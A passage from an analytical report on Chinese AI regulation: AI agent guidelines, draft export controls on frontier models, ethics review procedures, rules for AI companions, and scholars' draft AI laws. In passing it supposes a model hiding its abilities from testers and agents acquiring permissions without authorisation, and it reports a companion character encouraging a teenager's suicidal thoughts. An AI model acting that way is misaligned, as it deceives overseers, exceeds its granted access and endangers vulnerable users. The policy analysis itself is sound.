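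Individuals have received harsher penalties than companies usually do. People's Daily Online reports that a Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. They appealed, and the case was still open in January 2026. In September 2025, police announced that they had detained a man in Jiangsu province who had used AI to invent a story about two officials being punished.

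These cases and the campaign's figures are about paperwork, content and fraud. They show that Chinese regulators can find and correct thousands of small products within months. None of the published categories covers a model that is good at hacking or hides its abilities from testers, so they don't show how regulators would treat a leading developer with such a model.

### The agent framework of May 2026

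The policy that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued in May 2026 also sets out how regulators will supervise AI agents. Checking the text an agent produces is not enough, because it can also send an email or change a database. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a system tiered by risk. In high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety, agents will have to meet mandatory standards, and their operators will file with the government and recall faulty products. Companies in low-risk fields will largely regulate themselves.

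Besides leaving the final decision to users, the three agencies want to ban algorithms that cause addiction or exploit consumers. Officials plan a national platform that gives each agent a digital identity, so that investigators can trace an action to a particular agent and its operator. The platform could be useful in an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents took part. But it would help only if the agents kept their identities, and an agent that acquires permissions without authorisation might not keep its identity.

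The same document heavily promotes agents. It lists 19 uses for them, from smart factories to financial risk control, encourages state bodies to buy them, and repeats the AI Plus target of 70% adoption by 2027.

The framework is closer to a "blueprint", as City News Service calls it in its text, than to the "regulations" in the headline. Global Times gives the framework's title as *Implementation Guidelines on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. Guidelines of this kind instruct officials, but they are not a departmental rule and, like TC260's framework, carry no penalties of their own. The mandatory standards, filings and recalls will bind companies once ministries write them into standards and rules, and the standard on agent safety was still in preparation in September. Until those standards and rules are written, an agent that generates content for the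 Chinese public comes under the generative AI measures, like any other such service.

### The export limits proposed in October

The export proposal of October 2026 would affect Kimi K3 more directly than the agent framework would, because its criteria include a model's size and ability. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, of which six would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

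Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the AI entries. The prohibited ones include tools that use AI to write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive official category. The restricted ones include the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

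- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest used about a fifth of it. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 were the only Chinese models released since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters. The number will probably rise soon, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

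The top-ten condition is much vaguer. The drafters would accept a ranking based on overall performance, specialised skills, global usage, safety or training efficiency, and they don't name a body to do the ranking. DeepSeek has no model above 2 trillion parameters, but its heavy use by foreign developers could put it in a top ten for usage. Cheap, popular models could come under the controls while more capable but less popular ones did not.

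The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the size condition as applying to models trained on "important data", a category below core data. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）：同一AI模型，四种出海四种结论* (2026), instead read the draft as treating important data as a separate reason for control, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that a developer can avoid the data condition if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training set and several safeguards are in place, or if the data is lawfully public. Neither exception applies to the size condition. The lawyers' account is more detailed and more likely to be right.

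Moonshot's options under the draft would depend on how it sent the technology abroad. The next table is based on the Commerce Ministry's published answers, reprinted by IT之家.

| Route abroad for a model above the threshold | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
| A light version runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
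| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| A foreign company runs it on its own servers | Covered, with an ordinary licence |
| The developer releases a new model as open source | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

Kimi K3's published weights belong in the last row, but its unpublished training code and methods do not and could require a licence. A model whose weights are public before the rule takes effect needs no licence, while one released later needs at least an automatic licence, so ChinaTalk expects companies to bring releases forward.

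### Why Beijing wants the limits

The ministry gives safety as its main reason. It argues that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controls help keep AI under human control. It also says that it wants to encourage open source and that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* repeats these reasons in English.

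The safety argument explains the ban on attack tools well. It is less convincing for the size threshold, because foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, and a hacker can do considerable damage that way. They would need a licence to get the unpublished technology, so the threshold looks more like a way to protect a commercial and strategic lead. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property.

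The catalogue's history supports the same conclusion. China added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. The last revision, in July 2025, covered battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. The two motives are compatible, however, because open models are harder to control.

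### Has China adopted them?

China had not adopted the export limits by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still described the revisions as proposed, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did the same on 3 December.

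One part is already binding, though. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of them. Exports already under way on that date must also be registered, and companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no temporary system like this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks officials want better data before they settle the final rule.

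The clause on foreign owners closely matches a recent case. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Under the new system, a similar sale would need registration now and possibly an export licence later.

Registration has been quick so far, at least for well-known companies. On 22 October, six days after the system began, a social media account of the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government had an interest in publicising two easy cases, and companies that are waiting or have given up may not come forward.

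Developers have changed their products even without a final rule. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. The draft rule is probably not the only cause. Z.AI carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

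Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. It may have wanted to earn more from the model or keep it away from hackers. But under the draft, a company that keeps its weights in China can sell access to foreigners without an export licence, while one that publishes its weights has to apply for a licence, even if the ministry grants it automatically. If other developers follow Alibaba, China's frontier models will become less open, despite the ministry's promise to encourage open source.

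## What has ethics research put into the rules?

Ethics researchers gave China's AI rules much of their vocabulary and a few specific rights, such as a user's right to leave a conversation with a machine. Ministries added the procedures and some exemptions from them. Ethics review matters for powerful models because it can apply to a research project long before a developer has anything to file with the CAC.

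### From advice to procedure

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city government, published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Zeng Yi, who studies long-term risk, led the academy's work on ethics. The 15 principles covered research, use and governance, and the last encouraged continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

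A month later, MOST's governance expert committee issued eight national principles, including harmony, fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility. The committee also wanted research on long-term risk, but it referred to "more advanced" AI, while the Beijing group had named AGI and superintelligence.

The same committee went into more detail in the Ethical Norms of September 2021, which were only advisory. The norms set out separate duties for people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The committee wrote that people have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. It also wrote that suppliers should help vulnerable groups and offer them alternatives where necessary.

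The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on ethics in all of science and technology in March 2022. Ten bodies, including the science commission of the Central Military Commission, signed the trial measures on ethics review in September 2023. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) dates their publication to 8 October. The measures cover research on people, personal data and laboratory animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment or public order, so they are easier for a hospital to apply than for a chatbot company.

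MIIT published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025. The final measures are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when the ministry released them on 2 April. GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process* lists the ten bodies that signed them. The education ministry joined after the draft, and the culture ministry and the financial regulator dropped out.

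| Document | Who wrote or issued it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Research institutes, universities and companies | Broad aims, including work on AGI risk |
| National governance principles, June 2019 | MOST's expert committee | National endorsement of similar aims |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | The same committee | Duties by role, and a right to leave or stop an AI system |
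| Opinions on ethics, March 2022 | Party and State Council general offices | Political authority, for all sciences |
| Trial ethics review measures, September 2023 | Ten bodies led by MOST | Committees and a review procedure |
| AI ethics review measures, March 2026 | Ten bodies led by MIIT | Review criteria and service centres for AI |

The final rules differ from the 2025 draft in several ways. The drafters added privacy to the points that a committee must examine, moved human well-being from the end of that list to the beginning, and removed respect for intellectual property from the guiding principles. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the draft, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation of the final text.

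The final text also narrowed the risk assessment. The draft required applicants to consider the misuse and abuse of their technology as well as its intended use, whereas the final text asks for the risks of its "expected application". A committee can still ask about misuse, but it should have stayed on the form because it may be the larger danger with a capable general model.

### Reviewing an AI companion for older people

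Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to build a talking companion for people over 75 who live alone. The companion would store their conversations, remind them to take their medicine and detect when they sounded sad.

The company would probably need an ethics committee. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 measures, which require one where research touches ethically sensitive areas, and a product that works on lonely people's feelings is likely to count as sensitive. Article 12 allows an organisation without a committee to pay an outside service centre for the review. Geopolitechs claims that every company developing AI must have a committee, which goes further than the articles it translates. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company has to provide staff, an office and money, and let the committee work independently.

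The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan covers the algorithm, data sources, tests, funding and intended users. For an AI companion, a sensible risk assessment would address the risk that users stop seeing their friends, and the emergency plan would cover how to respond when a user talks about suicide.

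At least five committee members then meet. They may invite outside experts, who advise but cannot vote. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can do a simplified review, but the full committee must review the project if there is any doubt or disagreement. The members examine six groups of principles.

| Principle | What the committee examines | A question about the companion |
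|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; balance of risks and benefits | Are users less lonely after six months? |
| Fairness and justice | Choice of training data; protection against bias and exploitation | Does it understand regional dialects? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Performance in unusual conditions; users' ability to intervene | Can a confused user switch it off? |
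| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks | Does the user know it is a machine? |
| Accountability and traceability | Records of data, models and decisions; staff qualifications | Who answers for a wrong reminder about medicine? |
| Privacy protection | Collection, storage and use of personal data | Who can read the conversations? |

The committee has 30 days to decide, or longer in complex cases. It can approve the project, send it back or reject it. Geopolitechs translates the second outcome as "approval after modification", but *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (MIIT technology department, 2026) uses 修改后再审, "revise and review again". The Chinese is stricter because the company cannot start work on a promise to fix the problem later. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which has seven working days to reconsider if it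 finds the grounds sufficient.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The list has three entries:

- human–machine integration systems (人机融合系统) that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and apps that can sway public opinion, mobilise people or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

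It is unclear whether this list covers the companion. The companion would affect users' emotions, but "human–machine integration" may refer to a device physically connected to a person, such as a brain implant. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the list as high-risk activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health. That summary would easily cover the companion, but it leaves out the words about integration. The third entry would apply if the product adjusted a user's medicine without asking anyone.

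If the companion is on the list, the provincial authorities assemble a panel of experts, who check the committee's opinion within 30 days. Companies owned by the central government apply to their ministry instead. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. The two reviews together normally take about two months. Afterwards, the committee checks the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for ordinary projects.

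Article 26 makes expert review optional for a project that already goes through a filing or approval procedure for generative AI, synthetic media or recommendation algorithms, provided that regulators make ethics part of that procedure. MIIT presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Public chatbots are the most likely to qualify, and their filing tests are mostly about content.

A purely internal project would not qualify for the exemption, so ethics review could apply to some of the private research that the generative AI measures leave out. But none of the three entries obviously covers a model that writes code to improve its successor, so the developer's own committee might be its only reviewer.

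A committee can suspend or end a project if the risks change. The measures have no fines of their own. Article 32 refers to penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress, so a regulator would have to find a breach of one of those laws. According to Geopolitechs' commentary, companies must also submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, and delivery platforms must let humans override their systems, but neither duty is in the articles.

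### Do ethics committees change what companies build?

The Chinese system is too new to judge by results. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the measures do not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many projects a committee rejected or how many designs it changed.

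An American study gives some reason for optimism. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel at Stanford University that reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Applicants had to complete the review before they could receive money from a university fund. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. However, they were judging their own behaviour, and nobody compared their projects with similar unreviewed ones.

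The result may not carry over to a Chinese company. Stanford's panel had no product to sell, whereas members of a company's committee may have to decide whether to delay their own employer's product while a competitor launches. The rules require the committee to be independent, but that helps only if the company respects its independence. A service centre is further from the product, but it depends on fees from the companies whose projects it reviews. The final rules address one conflict of interest by barring a service centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

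### How emotional dependence became a legal matter

The CAC had included a vague call to prevent addiction in its 2023 rule on generative AI, without details or later enforcement. The issue became more urgent after a teenager in Florida killed himself. His mother sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, alleging that he had become deeply attached to a character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled the case.

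Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that people in Chinese policy circles often cite the Character.AI case. TC260 then listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction" among the risks in version 2.0 of its safety framework in September 2025. Three months later, the CAC published draft rules on AI that imitates human personalities.

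Singer and Sheehan describe how a lawsuit and a standards committee led to binding law, and they cite no study of Chinese users. Officials could also reuse remedies from years of limiting children's video games. Ethics researchers had contributed the general idea that people must be able to leave an AI system, but in Singer and Sheehan's account, a death abroad did more than research findings to produce the law.

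Legal scholars worked on the details. Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, proposed a test for when a conversation becomes an "emotional interaction". A conversation would qualify if the system met two of three criteria: it actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The test would regulate behaviour instead of a type of product, so a homework assistant could come under the rules halfway through a conversation.

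The CAC accepted comments on the draft until 25 January 2026. It issued the final rules with four other agencies on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The table compares the draft, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, with Latham & Watkins' summary of the final rules.

| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
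| Scope | Emotional interaction | Ongoing emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants, education and similar services excluded |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| A user mentions suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
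| Minors | A guardian must approve companionship services | Virtual partners and relatives banned; a guardian must approve other human-like services for children under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use, risk warnings and prompt help |

Most of the changes made the rules easier for companies to follow. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften the consent rule because nearly all developers train their models on conversations with users. Jeremy Daum, a scholar cited in their article, had warned that a suicidal user could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a private conversation. The final drafters may have listened to him, or to companies that did not want to keep enough staff on call.

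The rules became stricter for children and much weaker for older people. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the rules protect only minors from virtual relatives. The Hangzhou company could apparently offer an 80-year-old widow a companion that speaks like her dead husband, if it met the other requirements.

A company that offers an AI companion must assess the product's safety before launch and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. The product needs another assessment when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The company may not design the companion to replace real social contact, flatter users excessively or manipulate them into bad decisions. The companion must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and display the time they have spent after every two hours of continuous use.

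The service must also let the user leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and must not keep talking to delay the user. This duty is very close to the right to leave in the 2021 norms and is the best example of an ethics committee's principle becoming a duty that regulators can enforce. The wording alone does not prove that the drafters took the duty from the norms, since someone writing rules against addiction might have thought of an exit button anyway.

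If a breach is serious or a company refuses to correct a problem, regulators can stop the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. App stores must check the safety assessment and can refuse or remove an app, which is probably a bigger threat to the company than the fine.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the rules for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and calls for regulators to consider mental condition as well. This is a good point, because a depressed 40-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 80-year-old. But companies would have to collect or infer sensitive health information to apply the proposed standard. The paper also calls for clearer definitions and separate duties for companies that provide a service directly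 and those that supply its technology.

### Extending the rules to robots

A company can give an AI companion a face or a body as well as a voice. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang, Hong et al., 2026) describes layers of rules, with ethics review as the bottom layer. The rules on human-like AI cover conversation, a CAC draft covers digital humans on a screen, and MIIT's standards programme for humanoid robots covers machines that can also injure someone.

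On 2 December 2026 MIIT announced it would seek comments on a proposal for a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reports that the standard would limit emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging users to depend on them. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact beforehand, and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.

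The privacy requirements are also fairly specific. Robots would need users' informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage for biometric data, such as face scans. Whoever scrapped a robot would have to permanently erase its data. MIIT expects Chinese manufacturers to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, so there is some practical reason to write these requirements early.

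The proposal is not yet binding, because MIIT is still consulting on whether to develop the standard. If the ministry adopts it in this form, a robot companion will face stricter limits than an app. The stricter limits would make sense for physical contact but are harder to justify for emotional dependence, since the boy in Florida became attached to a character on a screen.

### Confucian, Marxist and rights-based arguments

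Chinese scholars offer different reasons for limiting an AI companion. In *Which Care? Whose Responsibility? And Why Family?* (2007), the Hong Kong philosopher Ruiping Fan defended care by the family on the basis of filial piety, the Confucian duty of children to honour and look after their parents. Confucius said that people who feed their parents without reverence treat them no better than animals. Fan was writing about long-term care, not AI, but his argument counts against a companion that makes it easier for a son to stop visiting.

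The draft's ban on imitating relatives fits this view well. The official vocabulary is weaker evidence of Confucian influence. The 2021 norms call for harmony (和谐) between humans and machines, but the Party also uses that word for social stability, so its use here does not show which philosophy the drafters had in mind.

Yang Jianlei's Marxist account of AI as a mere tool implies that the people who own and operate an AI companion are responsible for what it does. The 2021 committee reached the same conclusion, writing that humans bear ultimate responsibility. But the account does little to explain why a lonely person becomes attached to a tool, or what anyone owes that person when the company shuts it down.

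Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report from Fudan University, argue for a contract ethics between people and AI. This conflicts with Yang Jianlei's Marxist view that AI is a tool, because a tool cannot be a party to a contract. The binding rules fit Yang Jianlei's view, since they assign every duty to a company or an app store and none to the AI.

The rights-based argument starts from the individual user. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer at Renmin University, campaigned for China's Civil Code to have a separate book on personality rights. That book protects dignity, privacy and a person's likeness and voice. Under this approach, the main questions about the companion are whether the widow agreed to its use of her data and whether she can leave. Her children's absence would matter much less than it does to a Confucian.

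Most of the concrete protections in the final rules resemble the rights-based argument. Users can copy and delete their chat history, refuse consent for training on sensitive information, and complain to the provider. Confucian concern for the family is easier to see in the emergency contacts and parental controls. The CAC's draft named the Civil Code first among its legal bases. The opening article of the final rules, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), omits it and lists the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws and the regulations protecting minors online. The Code still applies, and the list ends with "etc.", so the omission may mean little.

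### Does ethics mainly serve the state?

Critics who charge that China's AI ethics rules serve political control have good evidence. According to CSET, the draft ethics measures are meant to ensure that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". One of the three entries on the expert review list concerns influence over public opinion and social consciousness. The content ban in the rules on human-like AI lists national security and subversion before suicide and emotional manipulation.

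The state also wants the products it is regulating. Dong and Wang note that the State Council called for assistants capable of emotional interaction in its 2017 plan, and for faster development of companion apps in AI Plus. MIIT is responsible for both AI ethics and the growth of the AI industry. In the final ethics measures, the ministries promise to help small companies with reviews and to provide standards, training and technical tools. This could make reviews better and cheaper, but a ministry with both jobs may be reluctant to let an ethics review stop a promising product.

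Individuals do gain something from the rules. A company now breaks a binding rule if it makes it hard for users to leave a conversation, sells their secrets or encourages a child to fall in love with a chatbot. The Party doesn't need these protections to stay in power, since censorship would work just as well without them.

The interests of the state and the individual conflict more directly over privacy. A company has to monitor what users tell their AI companions to notice when someone is desperate, and it must keep network logs as the law requires. It may not share a user's conversations with third parties without her explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise. These rules therefore give users some protection against advertisers seeking information about their health, but none against police with legal authority to ask what they said about the government.

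## How far do legal scholars shape AI legislation?

Chinese legal scholars have been better at changing the wording of AI rules than at persuading the state to create new regulators or permits. Since 2023, several groups of scholars have drafted complete AI laws. China still had no national AI law on 3 November 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on one, Caixin reported (Qin, 2026). Because the drafts cannot yet be compared with a finished statute, the 2023 generative AI measures and the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidance on AI disputes are better tests of the scholars' influence. Both have a final text.

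### The scholars' drafts

Zhou Hui's group at CASS published version 1.0 of its model law in August 2023. The title page in DigiChina's translation shows that the draft came out of a CASS research project on the state of AI ethics review in China. The group's main proposal was a negative list, under which developers would need a permit only for activities on the list. According to an abstract of DigiChina's forum on the draft, the group also wanted a National AI Office, so that ministries would not each regulate AI in their own way. Developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products) would have to report on their social responsibility, and AI systems would have to remain under human control. Those duties would apply to a powerful model whether or not anyone called it AGI.

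Requiring a permit for development would be a big change, since Moonshot doesn't need one from the CAC to train a model today. The CASS draft would have let the state step in before a public launch, but only if officials put frontier models on the list of what needs a permit. They could equally have limited the list to a few narrow uses.

The CASS group released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and combined the negative list with a record-keeping system, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company. Although version 2.0 was unofficial, some drafters were already advising the government on AI legislation. The project also had government funding, according to the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China’s expert draft AI law*.

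A month earlier, a second group had finished a rival text. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang, Yang and their co-drafters set out when a developer, provider or user would be liable for misuse of an AI tool. They would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases and would protect content that people make with AI's help. They gave special attention to "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

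Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes also released "version 1.0" of their own proposed AI law in October 2026. Yi and Shan (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, introduced it for Caixin by asking whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a language model gets something wrong, and how the victim of a face-swap video can collect evidence and defend her rights. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

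| Draft | Date | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| CASS model law 1.0 | August 2023 | Permits for activities on a negative list; a National AI Office; reports by foundation model developers |
| Zhang and Yang's draft | March 2024 | Special attention to "critical AI"; liability by role; training on copyrighted works in most cases |
| CASS model law 2.0 | April 2024 | Negative list combined with record-keeping |
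| Zhejiang University 1.0 | October 2026 | Specific user rights; relief from repeated checks and pre-launch procedures |

The drafters' emphasis appears to have shifted between 2023, when the CASS group wanted a new permit, and 2026, when the Zhejiang group was responding to complaints that companies already faced too many procedures. Meanwhile, the government had put growth and the spread of AI first. The scholars may have helped change officials' minds, but it is at least as likely that they adjusted their proposals to what officials would accept.

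The CASS group's most ambitious idea, a National AI Office, has made little visible progress. Ministries still divide AI regulation among themselves, which is the problem the office was supposed to solve, and three of them had to issue the agent guidelines of May 2026 jointly.

The rival drafters also work closely together. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui all contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a journal forum that also included a researcher from CAICT. The editors wrote that most academics by then wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. A legislator who consults legal scholars can therefore find support for several different laws.

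### How the generative AI measures changed in 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and the final text in July. DigiChina describes the draft as "significantly" revised. The table lists the main changes.

| Issue | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; research and internal use expressly excluded |
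| Training data | The provider must be able to guarantee that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Accuracy of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | The provider must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Assessment and filing | Every service for the public | Only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
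| Forbidden output | The provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | The provider must correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month limit |
| Penalties where no higher law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension; no fine |

Of the changes, the one to the training data clause most closely matches the scholars' published amendments. The final wording replaced an impossible guarantee with a duty to make efforts that a regulator could check, such as filtering out obviously bad data and documenting how this was done.

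But Baidu and other companies were lobbying too, and an engineer could easily have explained the problem to the CAC. The scholars' articles are therefore better evidence of why the CAC chose its wording than of why it gave way.

The narrower scope helped universities as well as companies, since a laboratory could now experiment with a model without meeting the duties of a public service. The removal of the fine is harder to attribute to company lobbying, since the CAC kept the power to suspend a service, which is a far heavier penalty. The CAC was able to set fines of this size, because its earlier rule on recommendation algorithms contains one. The deletion looks more like a gesture of goodwill to the industry than a valuable concession, whoever asked for it.

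Other ministries probably influenced the text as well. The final version adds provisions encouraging home-grown chips and the sharing of computing power, which are closer to the work of the NDRC, the second signatory, than to that of the CAC. A researcher who compared the final text only with law professors' articles would miss this.

Nearly all the changes made compliance easier for developers. The main exception in the table is the new duty to report forbidden output to the authorities, which a regulator had more reason to want than a professor did. The case is therefore decent evidence that scholars can help the CAC back down from an unworkable demand, but not that they can impose a new duty on companies that oppose it.

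The courier protections in the rule on recommendation algorithms are better evidence of scholars' influence, because delivery platforms had no obvious interest in them. Even then, the scholars had support from the press and from a leadership that was already disciplining technology companies.

### Tencent and "deep synthesis"

The clearest case of borrowed language began with a company, Tencent. Face-swap videos worried Chinese regulators from 2019, when an app called Zao let people put their own faces into film scenes. The usual Chinese word for a deepfake was 深度伪造, literally "deep forgery". Tencent's researchers preferred 深度合成, "deep synthesis", and the company's research institute used that term in a 2020 report on the commercial future of AI-generated content.

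The difference between "forgery" and "synthesis" matters to a company that sells the technology. "Forgery" implies deception, while "synthesis" also describes a navigation app's voice, a virtual newsreader or a character in a game. An official regulating forgery will naturally think of bans, but one regulating synthesis is more likely to think of labels and registration.

The CAC used Tencent's term "deep synthesis" in the title of a draft rule in January 2022 and of the final rule that November. It issued the final rule with MIIT and the police ministry, effective 10 January 2023. Officials are unlikely to have coined the term independently, because it was distinctive, Tencent had used it in print well before the draft, and a familiar alternative was available. The case for Tencent's influence on the vocabulary is therefore strong.

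Tencent did not necessarily get the rule it wanted, however. The word "synthesis" made the technology sound harmless, but it was broad enough for the drafters to define it to include text, sound and virtual scenes as well as faked faces, which helped bring more of the technology under regulation. When ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, the CAC already had a finished rule that covered machine-written text.

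### What a match can prove

A match between an article and a later rule is most convincing as evidence of scholarly influence when the wording is unusual, the article came first, and its author wanted something that companies and ministries did not. "Deep synthesis" is an unusual term, and it appeared in an article before it appeared in a rule. The training data clause also followed an article, and its wording is perhaps partly unusual, but companies or ministries wanted it too.

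Publication dates can also mislead, because scholars sometimes explain a regulator's ideas to the public after the regulator has settled on them. When the CAC released its draft on human-like AI in December 2025, its WeChat account carried an article by Lin Wei, president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Lin called the draft's approach forward-looking, precise and systematic, as Global Times reported in *China’s cyberspace authority releases draft measures to regulate anthropomorphic AI interaction services*. A researcher who later found the same ideas in Lin's article and the final rule could wrongly conclude that they started with him. Lin may have advised the CAC earlier, but the article is not evidence that he did.

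Influence is also hard to trace in the scholars' drafts of a full AI law. Government advisers helped write them and may have included ideas they had already heard from officials. If a future AI law contains a negative list, the CASS group will have a good claim to have proposed it first in print, but it would take meeting minutes or interviews to show that the legislature would not have thought of it otherwise.

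### Who pays when AI does harm?

In an interview with Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at CASS, said that one of the gaps legislators should fill is how responsibility is divided between developers, providers and users. Zhang and Yang had already proposed rules for the same three roles in 2024. On 7 September 2026, before the legislature had acted, the Supreme People's Court gave lower courts 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (*关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 2026).

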